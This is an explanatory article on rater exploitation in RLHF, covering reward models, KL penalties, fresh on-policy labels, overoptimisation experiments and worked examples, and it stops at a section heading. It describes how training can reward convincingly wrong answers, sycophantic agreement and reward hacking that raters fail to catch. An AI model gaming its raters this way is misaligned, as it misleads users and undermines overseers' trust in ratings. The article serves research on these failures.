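# Rater exploitation when language models are trained on fresh human feedback

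## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether an answer is clear or helpful. Raters make mistakes, some of them predictable. Rater exploitation is a rise in ratings that comes from such mistakes rather than from better outputs. The term does not imply intent in the model, because training reinforces whatever earned a high rating, even if the rating was a mistake.

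Christiano and colleagues gave the method its present form in 2017, when they trained agents to play Atari games using human choices between pairs of play sequences. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version November 2026) describes it as one component of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on web text. Post-training usually starts with examples of questions and good answers, which teach the model to reply to a question instead of continuing the text. Some later stages reward results that a computer can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Human preferences mainly shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

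### One cycle of training

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

Suppose a prompt asks for a program that decides whether a given year is a leap year. The developer samples two responses from the policy and shows them to a rater. The first program checks only whether the year is divisible by four. The second also handles century years, which are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The rater has a few minutes, tries both programs on 2023, 2024 and 2000, and gets the right answer every time. The rater picks the first program because it is shorter and easier to read, without noticing that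 it is wrong about 1900 and 2100.

Lambert puts the price of a human choice like this one in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and reinforcement learning needs a score for every output the model generates during training. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. Once trained, it can score outputs that no person has seen.

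The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If the reward model gives response y to prompt x the score r(x, y), the probability that a rater picks y₁ over y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 about 95 per cent. Fitting means adjusting the network so as to minimise

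−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

averaged over all the comparisons that raters have made. Only gaps between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score leaves each probability where it was.

Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that this step assumes that a person has some underlying valuation of the outputs, and that this valuation produces the visible choices in a particular way. Bradley–Terry attributes disagreement between raters to chance variation around fixed scores. If 73 of every 100 raters pick the short leap-year program, a well-fitted reward model scores it one point above the correct program. The scores are the same whether the 73 had a good reason for their choice or hadn't thought of the year 1900.

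In the last step the developer changes the policy so that its outputs earn higher scores. Pushing on the score alone tends to ruin the model, so most implementations subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is the policy before this step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is computed by sampling responses from π and averaging the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). The penalty is large when the new policy often produces responses that the old one almost never produced. The coefficient β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized.

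This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. With t written for 1/β, the best policy is

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × e^(t × r(x, y)).

The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its score, where t is the optimisation strength. If the starting policy writes the short leap-year program 20 per cent of the time and the correct one 80 per cent, and the short one scores a point higher, then t = 1 raises the short program's share to 40 per cent and t = 3 raises it to 83 per cent. Actual training only approximates this formula, but it can likewise turn a modest preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

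### True quality, rater score and rater error

Three quantities describe what went wrong with the leap-year program. True quality, R*, is how good a response is by the standard the developer cares about. For this prompt, let it be 1 if the program is right about every year and 0 otherwise. The rater score, H, is the average judgement that the actual raters would give under their actual working conditions. Suppose 90 per cent of them would approve the short program after their few quick tests, and 80 per cent would approve the correct one, whose extra conditions put some of them off. Rater error, b, is the difference:

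b = H − R*.

| | R* | H | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short program, wrong about 1900 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Longer program, always right | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The ranking by H is the reverse of the ranking by R*. The difference between the two errors causes the reversal. If raters overrated every response by the same amount, a model that learns from comparisons would not be harmed, because the excess would cancel.

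Rater error differs from random noise. Some raters will mistype a year or click the wrong button. If these slips are independent, collecting more ratings averages them out. The typical error in the mean of 100 ratings is a tenth of the error in a single rating. But more ratings do not reduce b. If everyone tries 2023, 2024 and 2000, a million raters will approve the short program at the same rate as a hundred, and the developer will only get a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

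Casper and colleagues describe, and then criticise, the standard mathematical model of feedback, which treats it as a person's judgement plus random noise. Their survey gives several reasons to expect errors that do not average out. Raters work under time limits and their attention fades. Many are paid by the example, which encourages them to cut corners. Mistakes can also be correlated across raters. For example, raters asked to select text that satisfies certain constraints may drift towards evasive answers with little content. A reward model fitted to such data learns which answers people approve of, and those answers are not always good.

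The size of b in practice is less clear. Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", whereas labels from an AI judge are low-noise and high-bias. But the same book lists several systematic human biases, including a preference for long answers and flattery and a tendency to judge a response by its opening. Even if the average error is low, the error on particular responses can be very large, and the formula for π_t raises the probability of responses with high scores.

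### Three degrees of fresh feedback

A reward model learns from ratings of outputs that the policy produced at the time of rating. Optimisation then changes the policy, and the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its data. Its mistakes about H on such text are called extrapolation error. If optimisation continues far enough, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. The natural remedy is to have people rate outputs from the current policy. These ratings are called fresh, or on-policy, labels, and one cycle of sampling, rating and updating is a round. Lambert notes that people use "on-policy" somewhat loosely in preference collection, for data from the current family of models and not strictly from the latest version.

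It is tempting to say that fresh feedback replaces the reward model. How true this is depends on the arrangement.

The mildest arrangement keeps the reward model and refits it every round. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes a loop in which developers train the reward model on preference data, update the policy to score higher on it, sample pairs of responses from the updated policy, and have human evaluators label them for the next round. In an early large example, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week and had crowdworkers interact with the new policies. They reported that this significantly improved the models, as judged by the crowdworkers, and greatly improved the dataset,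 as judged by their own reward models. Both results measure either human approval (H) or a prediction of it, so on their own they cannot distinguish a gain in R* from a gain in b.

Repeated rounds have since become normal. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), an attempt to give open-source developers a reproducible version of the procedure, cites Claude and Meta's Llama 2 as evidence that it works. According to Lambert, training a leading model such as ChatGPT or Claude had come to involve many rounds by 2026. Their makers have not released the full details, and the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown. With repeated rounds, the reward model still supplies every score between one collection of ratings and the next, and the only difference is that its data is newer.

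Developers can also drop the separate reward network and update the policy directly on new labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the chosen response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting policy. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single responses that somebody has marked good or bad, rather than from pairs. Either method can run on a fixed dataset. In their online forms, the developer samples new responses from the current policy and has them labelled before each update.

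Something of the reward model survives even so. Lambert stresses that DPO fits an implicit one, in which a response's score is

β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss from before, with this expression in place of r. The policy itself now predicts what raters choose, and it still has to generalise to responses that nobody has rated. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result by starting with separate steps for reward learning and policy learning on a growing set of preferences, then showing that a single update rule can replace both.

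Online versions of DPO often still use an explicit reward model to label responses. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes iterative DPO as a procedure that generates thousands of responses per batch and has a reward model judge them. *AERO* (2026) samples 20 candidate responses per prompt from the latest policy, sends pairs on which several reward models disagree to a trusted source of labels, and has the reward models label the rest. It uses the reward models' labels to update the policy but not to train the reward models, which would otherwise learn from their own predictions. A reader therefore can't tell from the term "online DPO" alone whether a person looked at the outputs.

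At the far end, the reactions of live users serve as the reward. A user may press a thumbs-up button or choose between two answers. Users also react implicitly, by asking for a new answer, closing the tab or writing an angry message. If the developer uses these reactions directly as the reward, training needs no learned model of the rater. If the developer first trains a network to predict the thumbs-up, the method is the same as in the mildest arrangement, with customers in place of annotators. Lambert writes that whether companies train on such data or only use it to compare models varies by application; makers of image generators such as Midjourney do train on which picture a user selects.

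Live feedback also changes who the rater is. Annotators are paid and follow instructions, though these vary greatly in detail. Bai and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest response but mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. Users, unlike most annotators, usually have a use for the answer and may know the subject far better, but nobody has told them what to reward. Their thumbs-up can mean that the answer was correct or that it was pleasant to read. In the leap-year case, a user might press the button months before the program reached a year it handled wrongly. Casper and colleagues add that freely sourced data from users can be biased, or even poisoned by someone who wants to corrupt the model. Annotators and users can therefore have quite different values of b for the same response.

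### What remains to optimise

The score that a reward model gives to a response has three parts:

r = R* + b + e,

where e is the reward model's own error in predicting H, and all the terms are on a common scale. Fresh labels act on e. They leave b alone, unless the raters learn from experience or somebody changes how they work: a person who tries 2023, 2024 and 2000 in the first round will probably try them again in the tenth. As e shrinks, training comes closer to optimising H itself, the judgement of particular people with a particular amount of time and information. So the question is what a developer is really optimising once the learned proxy is fresh or gone, and how much of each further rise in H comes from R* and how much from b.

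## The reward-model error that fresh labels remove

The split of a score into true quality, rater error and reward-model error applies to whole policies as well as to single responses. Averaging it over all of a policy's responses gives the exact amount of quality that training failed to deliver, and how much of that loss new ratings can recover.

### Three terms in the lost quality

Let p* be the best policy available, meaning the one with the highest average true quality, and let p be the policy that training actually produced. Write J_H(p) for the expected rater score of p, which is the average of H over the prompts and over the responses p gives to them. Write E_p[b] for the average rater error on the same responses. Since R* = H − b for every response, the average true quality of p is J_H(p) − E_p[b], and that of p* is J_H(p*) − E_p*[b]. Subtracting the one from the other gives

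loss in true quality = [J_H(p*) − J_H(p)] + E_p[b] − E_p*[b].

The bracketed term is the rater-score gap, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one in the raters' judgement. E_p[b] is how much raters overrate what the trained policy writes, and E_p*[b] is how much they overrate what the best policy would write. The equation is plain algebra, so it holds for any raters and any training method.

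Take the leap-year prompt again. The best policy always writes the longer, correct program, for a rater score of 0.8 and a rater error of −0.2. Suppose training has produced a policy that writes the short, wrong program 83 per cent of the time. Its average rater score is 0.883, its average rater error is 0.713, and its true quality is only 0.17, against 1 for the best policy. The identity reads

0.83 = (0.800 − 0.883) + 0.713 − (−0.200).

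The rater-score gap is negative here because raters rate the trained policy higher than the perfect one. A developer who looked only at the ratings would conclude that training had gone very well.

To see what fresh labels do to the gap, start from the reward model's score, which is H plus its own error e. Suppose training has succeeded on its own terms, so that p earns at least as high an average score from the reward model as p* would. (The KL penalty adds a correction, left out here.) Then the average of H + e is at least as high under p as under p*, and rearranging gives

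J_H(p*) − J_H(p) ≤ E_p[e] − E_p*[e].

The gap can therefore be large only if the reward model overrates what the policy now writes or underrates what the best policy would write. Fresh labels act directly on the overrating, because raters score the policy's current outputs and the next reward model learns from those scores. They do much less to correct the underrating. If the policy never produces the best responses, raters never see them, and the reward model continues to underrate them.

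Nothing in this process reduces the rater-error terms. E_p*[b] is a constant, fixed by the raters and the best policy. E_p[b] changes with the policy, and optimisation tends to raise it.

### Why old ratings go out of date

Collecting more ratings of the starting policy's outputs generally won't make the reward model accurate everywhere, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, so fitting finds the best approximation on the outputs in the data. Once training has changed the policy's outputs, a different approximation would be best, and the old one remains worse however many ratings of the old outputs the developer collects. For example, if longer answers were always better among the rated outputs, the reward model may learn that longer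 is better without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers far longer than people want.

Ackermann and colleagues propose reducing reward-model error by reweighting the old comparisons instead of collecting new ratings. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write one of the two responses, and twice as likely to write the other, that comparison counts six times in the next fit. This fits the reward model mainly to the kind of text the policy now writes. The method beat standard RLHF in tests on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Its guarantee weakens as the largest weight grows, so it is least dependable when the policy has moved to text that the starting policy almost never produced. Because it reuses the old judgements, it can reduce only e.

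### What extra rounds are worth

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave an early estimate of the value of repeated rounds, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters and treated its scores as the truth. Such a stand-in is called a gold labeller. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models.

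Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − β log d),

with natural logarithms. Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how much each unit of distance brings at first and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The score climbs, peaks and then falls, which is overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to reward models judging outputs unlike their training data, and they found that larger reward models had a smaller β.

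Now divide the same distance into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. One round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of them add up to

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 20, values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, a single round gains 20 × (1 − 0.2 × 3.0), or about 8.0 points. Four rounds, each covering a distance of 5, gain about 3.4 points each, for a total of about 13.6. Every doubling of the number of rounds adds about 2.8 points, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two.

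The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, so that four steps of 5 end at a distance of 20. Gao and colleagues did not run the repeated rounds, and they expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds because the curve does not hold for very short distances. In the example, the formula would give 22.8 points for forty rounds, more than the 20 the policy would gain if β were zero.

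Extra rounds also don't change the α term in the formula from Gao and colleagues, who connect part of that term to ordinary noise in the reward model. Suppose a score is quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Picking high-scoring responses then raises the score, but on average only half of that rise is better quality, and the rest is noise.

### Four rounds in simulation

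Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the rounds that Gao and colleagues had only calculated. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models 70 or 160 million, and their gold labeller 7 billion. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold labeller picked the better one. They then trained a reward model on these choices and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, using eight random seeds for every design except one, which had four.

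After a single round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the designs that restarted the policy each time no longer showed this collapse, even when the reward model was trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons. That reward model had no more data than the first one, so the improvement came from what the data covered rather than how much there was.

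Pooling the comparisons from all rounds did better still, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The amount of data probably does matter here, since the pool was four times as large by the end. When Wolf and colleagues drew from all four rounds but kept the total number of comparisons constant, the result was only slightly better than using the newest comparisons alone. Combining the successive reward models, by averaging either their scores or their weights, helped little with the 70-million-parameter models. With the larger models, averaging the scores did almost as well as pooling the data.

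The most reliable design restarted each round from the original policy and kept only the improved reward model. Policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. In one such design, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the reward model had fresh data each time. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies gave steady improvement but did not fix the worst runs.

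This result is in tension with the Gao formula, which assumes that each round continues from the last. The result doesn't refute the formula, because Wolf and colleagues ran every round to its full length, whereas in the formula each round stops after a fraction of the distance. But a developer can't rely on new labels to repair a policy that an earlier reward model has already damaged.

Progress flattened after three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after four. Average scores understate the remaining overoptimisation. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of reward-model and gold scores, the gap between them grew again at high KL divergence in every round. The models are tiny by current standards, so the ranking of the designs is probably more informative than the size of the effects.

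A larger experiment at Google DeepMind supports the same conclusion. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 9 billion parameters on choices simulated by a much larger model that had learned from real human feedback. The offline version collected all its choices on the starting policy's responses. The periodic version retrained after every 25,600 choices, and the online versions updated after every 64. The best online version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline version's result with 200,000. Extrapolating the curves, Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million choices.

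Asghari and colleagues' online method keeps a reward model. Versions that updated the policy directly on the choices did better than offline training but clearly worse than the method with a reward model. Earlier online methods also often improved for a while and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

### Outputs that nobody rates

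All these experiments mostly collect labels on whatever the policy writes. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* calls this passive sampling, since it relies on the policy's own randomness to produce anything new. The drawback appears in the bound on the rater-score gap as the reward model's underrating of responses that the best policy would give.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that the cost can be severe even with only two possible responses. They consider online DPO with one labelled pair per round. For some starting policies there is a fixed chance that every policy stays well short of the best for as many as

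½ × e^(t/8)

rounds, where t is the optimisation strength. At t = 100 that is about 134,000 rounds. The reason is simple. The starting policy gives the better response so little probability that it never comes up, and every label compares the worse response with itself. A policy that almost never wrote the full leap-year rule would be in this position, and even perfect raters could not help it.

The usual remedy is to reward the policy for trying uncertain responses, and Xie and colleagues add such a bonus to DPO. For each prompt, Asghari and colleagues sample sixteen responses, score them with a hundred small variants of the reward model, and have raters label the pair on which the variants disagree most. This gets more information out of each label, but all sixteen responses still come from the current policy, so raters will still miss responses it practically never writes.

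Even when a new response reaches a rater, the label may provide little information if the rival response comes from an older, much weaker policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that is 5 points better than its rival wins 99.3 per cent of the time, and one that is 6 points better wins 99.8 per cent, so telling the two apart takes a great many comparisons. Against a rival as good as the weaker of the two, the same one-point difference would raise the win rate from 50 to 73 per cent. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that pairing new responses with those of the original policy is a poor use of labels, because the new ones win whether or not they are any good. Its algorithm periodically replaces the original policy with a recent version as the source of rival responses.

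### When retraining reinforces an error

In the cases so far, retraining has at worst failed to help. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes conditions under which it makes the reward model's errors worse. The policy's outputs become the next reward model's training data, yet standard training treats the current reward model as fixed. An update that accounted for the coming retraining would discount outputs that the reward model overrates, since their scores are about to fall. The standard update instead trains the policy to produce more of these outputs, which then fill the next reward model's training data.

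Their clearest demonstration is a toy problem in which each response is a point in ten-dimensional space and true quality has a single narrow peak. The reward model was a small network retrained continually on the 50 most recent samples. The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away from it, even though every label was exactly right. The drift was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true quality, and a larger network often helped a lot.

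Gauthier and colleagues also tested a correction on a language model with a billion parameters, lowering a response's score according to how much the reward model appears to overrate it. When the correction used the labeller's judgements of the candidate responses, a separate judge model preferred the corrected policy's answers in 63 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. Getting these judgements from people would be expensive. When the correction instead estimated the overrating from changes in the reward model, the figure was 55 per cent.

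Training could adjust only the final layer of their reward model, which limits what the model can represent, so the result may be weak evidence about the large reward models that leading developers can afford. But it does qualify the claim that fresh labels shrink the rater-score gap. The claim holds if the reward model has enough capacity to learn the correction.

### Viewers in place of a reward model

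*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), by the OneRec Team, contains a rare direct comparison between live user reactions and a learned reward model, on the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou. The system recommends videos rather than writing text, but it generates each recommendation token by token, much as a language model does, and trains by reinforcement learning.

The user-signal reward comes mainly from viewing time. Since people spend longer on long videos, the system ranks each viewing against the same person's history with videos of similar length. Viewings in the top quarter of a batch count +1, an explicit "dislike" counts −1, and the rest count 0.

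The team first tested whether it mattered which system's recommendations viewers were reacting to. When the training data included only reactions to the older system's recommendations, time spent in the main app rose by 0.165 per cent over the previous version of OneRec, while comments fell by 5 per cent. When the data also included reactions to OneRec's own recommendations, time in the app rose by 0.227 per cent and comments by 6.4 per cent. The amount of data was about the same in both cases, so the difference is evidence from real users that on-policy feedback is more useful.

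The team then compared user signals with a learned reward model. Both versions used the new architecture, and the figures are changes in the main app relative to the previous version of OneRec.

| Measure | Reward model | User signals |
|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% |
| Time watching videos | +0.537% | +0.610% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% |

User signals did slightly better than the reward model on time in the app, which the team regards as the most important measure, but far worse on likes and comments. Each method did best on roughly what it had trained on. The reward model combined several objectives, while the user signals were mostly viewing time.

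According to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, rewards based on user feedback can avoid reward hacking, its term for exploiting patterns in the reward model that bring no real improvement. User feedback does remove e, because there is no predictor left to exploit, but it does not necessarily remove b. If true quality means that people are glad of what they watched, viewing time is a rater score with its own error, and time in the app is too similar to viewing time to reveal that error. The measures in the table are all forms of engagement, so the test shows which method raised engagement but cannot distinguish a gain in R* from a gain in b.

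One result does suggest a harm that the reward did not account for. When the finished system handled every request in a test group, views of cold-start videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 45 per cent in the main app and 37 per cent in its lighter version. The team calls this drop a critical challenge.

### A labeller that is right by definition

The simulations have a more basic limitation. In the experiments by Gao, Wolf and Asghari and their colleagues, the same model supplies the labels and grades the trained policy. H and R* are therefore equal, b is zero for every response, and both rater-error terms drop out of the identity. This leaves only the rater-score gap, which is the part that fresh labels can reduce. Gauthier and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having a different model judge the final answers, though that model's preferences are not ground truth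 either.

Gao and colleagues write that the main limitation of their work is that their setting does not capture the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. This mismatch includes cases where labellers choose an option that only appears to match their intent. A gold labeller trained on human ratings may well have learned such mistakes, but the simulation counts them as correct.

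Suppose a gold labeller has learned to score programs as the leap-year raters do, and gives the short program 0.9 and the correct one 0.8. A starting policy that writes the short program 20 per cent of the time has an average gold score of 0.82. Training raises the short program's share to 83 per cent and the average gold score to 0.883. In the simulation, this looks like steady improvement with no overoptimisation, even though the share of correct programs falls from 80 per cent to 17 per cent.

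## How a consistent rater mistake becomes the training goal

To look at rater error alone, suppose that the developer knows the rater score H of every possible response exactly, so that fresh labels have nothing left to correct. Training turns the starting policy p_base into

p_t(y) ∝ p_base(y) × e^(t × H(y)),

which is the same tilting formula as before, with H in place of the reward model's score.

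### Three kinds of answer

Suppose the starting policy's answers to a factual question are correct 60 per cent of the time, plainly wrong 30 per cent of the time and convincingly wrong 10 per cent of the time. The convincingly wrong answers are fluent, confident and free of the caveats that make careful answers tedious to read. The true quality of a correct answer is 1, and that of any wrong answer is 0. Raters give correct and plainly wrong answers these scores, but they give convincingly wrong answers 1.2, so they are exactly right about 90 per cent of the starting policy's answers.

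| t | Correct | Plainly wrong | Convincingly wrong | Average rater score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 72% | 13% | 15% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.2% | 31% | 1.06 |
| 10 | 45% | under 0.01% | 55% | 1.11 |

The correct share peaks at about 76 per cent near t = 2.3, drops below its starting level near t = 6.9 and then falls towards zero. The average rater score rises throughout.

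Early on, training mostly removes plainly wrong answers, which raters catch, so correct answers and convincingly wrong ones both become more common. By t = 3, hardly any plainly wrong answers are left. Since every correct answer scores exactly 1, the policy can then raise its score only by replacing correct answers with convincingly wrong ones. The ratio of convincingly wrong to correct answers starts at 1 to 6 and doubles every 3.5 units of t.

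The rise and fall looks like the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, but in their simulation a better reward model would have reduced it. Here, raters in a new labelling round just give the convincingly wrong answers 1.2 again. In terms of the three-part identity, the policy at t = 10 has lost 0.55 in true quality, although its rater score is 0.11 higher than an always-correct policy's.

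A KL penalty of ordinary size would hardly prevent this. At t = 10 the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is only 0.81, whereas the collapse in Wolf and colleagues' simulation came at about 200. The policy can exploit these raters just by writing more often what it already wrote one time in ten, without producing strange text.

### Average error and worst-case error

A developer might hope to rule this out by having experts check an initial batch of labels before training. If the raters' average error turned out to be tiny, training on their labels would seem safe.

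Suppose convincingly wrong answers were a hundred times rarer, so that the starting policy gave 60 per cent correct, 39.9 per cent plainly wrong and 0.1 per cent convincingly wrong answers. The average rater error would be 0.0012, and the correlation between rater score and true quality would be 0.997. A batch of 1,000 answers would have a 37 per cent chance of containing no convincingly wrong answer. Training would go very well at first, with 99 per cent of answers correct at t = 10. But convincingly wrong answers would make up half of the output at t = 32 and 83 per cent at t = 40. In the original example they overtook correct answers at t = 9. Making them a hundred times rarer therefore only delays this result, because exponential growth makes up for a low starting probability with little extra t.

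The average over the first batch weights each response by how often the starting policy writes it, but the later loss depends on how often the trained policy does. At t = 40 the policy gives convincingly wrong answers 832 times as often as it did at the start, so the raters' mistake about them counts 832 times as much. Unless the ratio between the two frequencies is bounded, the first-batch average gives no useful bound on the later loss.

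A bound that holds for every response is a different matter. Suppose the rater error is never larger than ε in either direction, whatever the policy writes. The average error then lies between −ε and ε under any policy, so the two rater-error terms in the identity can add at most 2ε to the loss. The rater-score gap has a limit too. Since p_t maximises the average rater score minus KL/t, the best policy p* cannot do better on that objective, and rearranging gives a gap of at most KL(p* ‖ p_base)/t. Together,

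loss in true quality ≤ KL(p* ‖ p_base)/t + 2ε.

Stronger optimisation shrinks the first term and does not change the second, so the loss cannot grow without limit. When quality is either 0 or 1, any ε below one half keeps every correct answer above every wrong one. In the three-answer example ε is 1.2, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

Nobody can verify a uniform bound by sampling, because it covers responses that no one has seen. Some researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that need only an average over the starting policy's outputs and a limit on how far training may move the policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the score being optimised has some correlation r with true quality under the starting policy. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising that score leaves true quality lower than it was at the start. The three-answer example,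 with a correlation of 0.72, meets this definition once t passes 6.9.

The proposed remedy replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (p/p_base − 1)² under the starting policy. The difference matters most for rare responses. If a policy writes only answers that made up 0.1 per cent of the starting policy's output, its KL divergence is 6.9 and its chi-squared divergence is 999. *Correlated Proxies* proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward under the chi-squared penalty, and reports higher true reward than with the usual regularisation in several benchmark environments.

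*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the weight of the penalty as the score's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). To set the weight, a developer needs to know r, which requires a trustworthy measurement of true quality on the starting policy's outputs. At r = 0.997, the weight is small but not zero, and the remaining penalty stops the rare answers from taking over. However, it also applies equally to rare responses that are truly excellent.

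How badly a KL penalty can fail depends on how extreme the errors get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error, and calls the error heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. With heavy-tailed error, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. It does this by giving a total probability of about c/x, for some constant c, to responses whose error exceeds a large number x. This adds roughly c to the average score, while the KL divergence approaches zero as x grows.

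Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty brings arbitrarily high true quality. The three-answer policy still goes wrong, even though an error of 1.2 is bounded and therefore light-tailed, because the theorem's other conditions aren't met. The raters' error falls only on wrong answers, so it is not independent of quality. Quality also stops at 1, and the theorem applies only if quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues think that independence probably fails in practice.

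Their measurements of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13, and doing so would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are somewhat reassuring about nonsense strings, but they are weak evidence about human raters, whose mistakes are more likely to concern ordinary text that the policy can easily produce.

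### When training amplifies agreement

Favoring responses that agree with a user's false belief is a plausible example of such a mistake, because raters may like agreement and models can easily produce it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training increases this agreement. They count a response as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the prompt states or implies.

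Their first theorem covers any behaviour. Let g(y) be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and let r be whatever score training optimises. Then

change in the behaviour's share = Cov(g, e^(t × r)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(t × r), and both Z and the covariance refer to the starting policy. So a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it goes together with high exponential scores before training. If q is the behaviour's starting share, the same result reads

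change = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(t × r) among responses with the behaviour and m₀ the average among the rest. For correct answers in the three-answer example at t = 10, m₁ is about 22,000, m₀ about 40,700 and Z about 29,500. The change is 0.24 × (−18,700) / 29,500, or −0.15, which is the drop from 60 to 45 per cent.

Under weak optimisation, e^(t × r) is close to 1 + t × r, so the behaviour spreads if responses that show it have a higher ordinary average score than responses that do not. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. In the example, correct answers average 1 and the others together average 0.3, so the correct share rises at first. This reverses later because the highest scores come to dominate an exponential average. A mean gap measured before training therefore predicts the policy's initial direction, but not necessarily where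 it ends up.

Stronger optimisation can also help by reversing a rise in agreement. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement has a higher average score than correction, but a few corrections score extremely well, so agreement rises under weak optimisation and falls under strong optimisation.

They also conclude from the factor q(1 − q) that the amplification effectively disappears when the starting policy is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, because the factor is then close to zero. That is true at a given moderate t, but a confident starting policy seems to delay the amplification rather than prevent it. Convincingly wrong answers with a starting share of 0.1 per cent have a factor of only 0.001, and they still made up half of the output by t = 32.

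The same analysis covers best-of-N sampling, in which the developer draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Let U be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. Then

change in the behaviour's share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

This formula uses only the ranking, so the size of the overrating makes no difference. With the three-answer policy, the correct share is 72 per cent at N = 2, 65 per cent at N = 4, 43 per cent at N = 8 and 19 per cent at N = 16. These shares would be the same if raters gave convincingly wrong answers 1.01 instead of 1.2. The tilted policy does depend on the size of the overrating. With 1.01, its correct share at t = 10 would be 84 per cent.

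### From the raters' preferences to the reward

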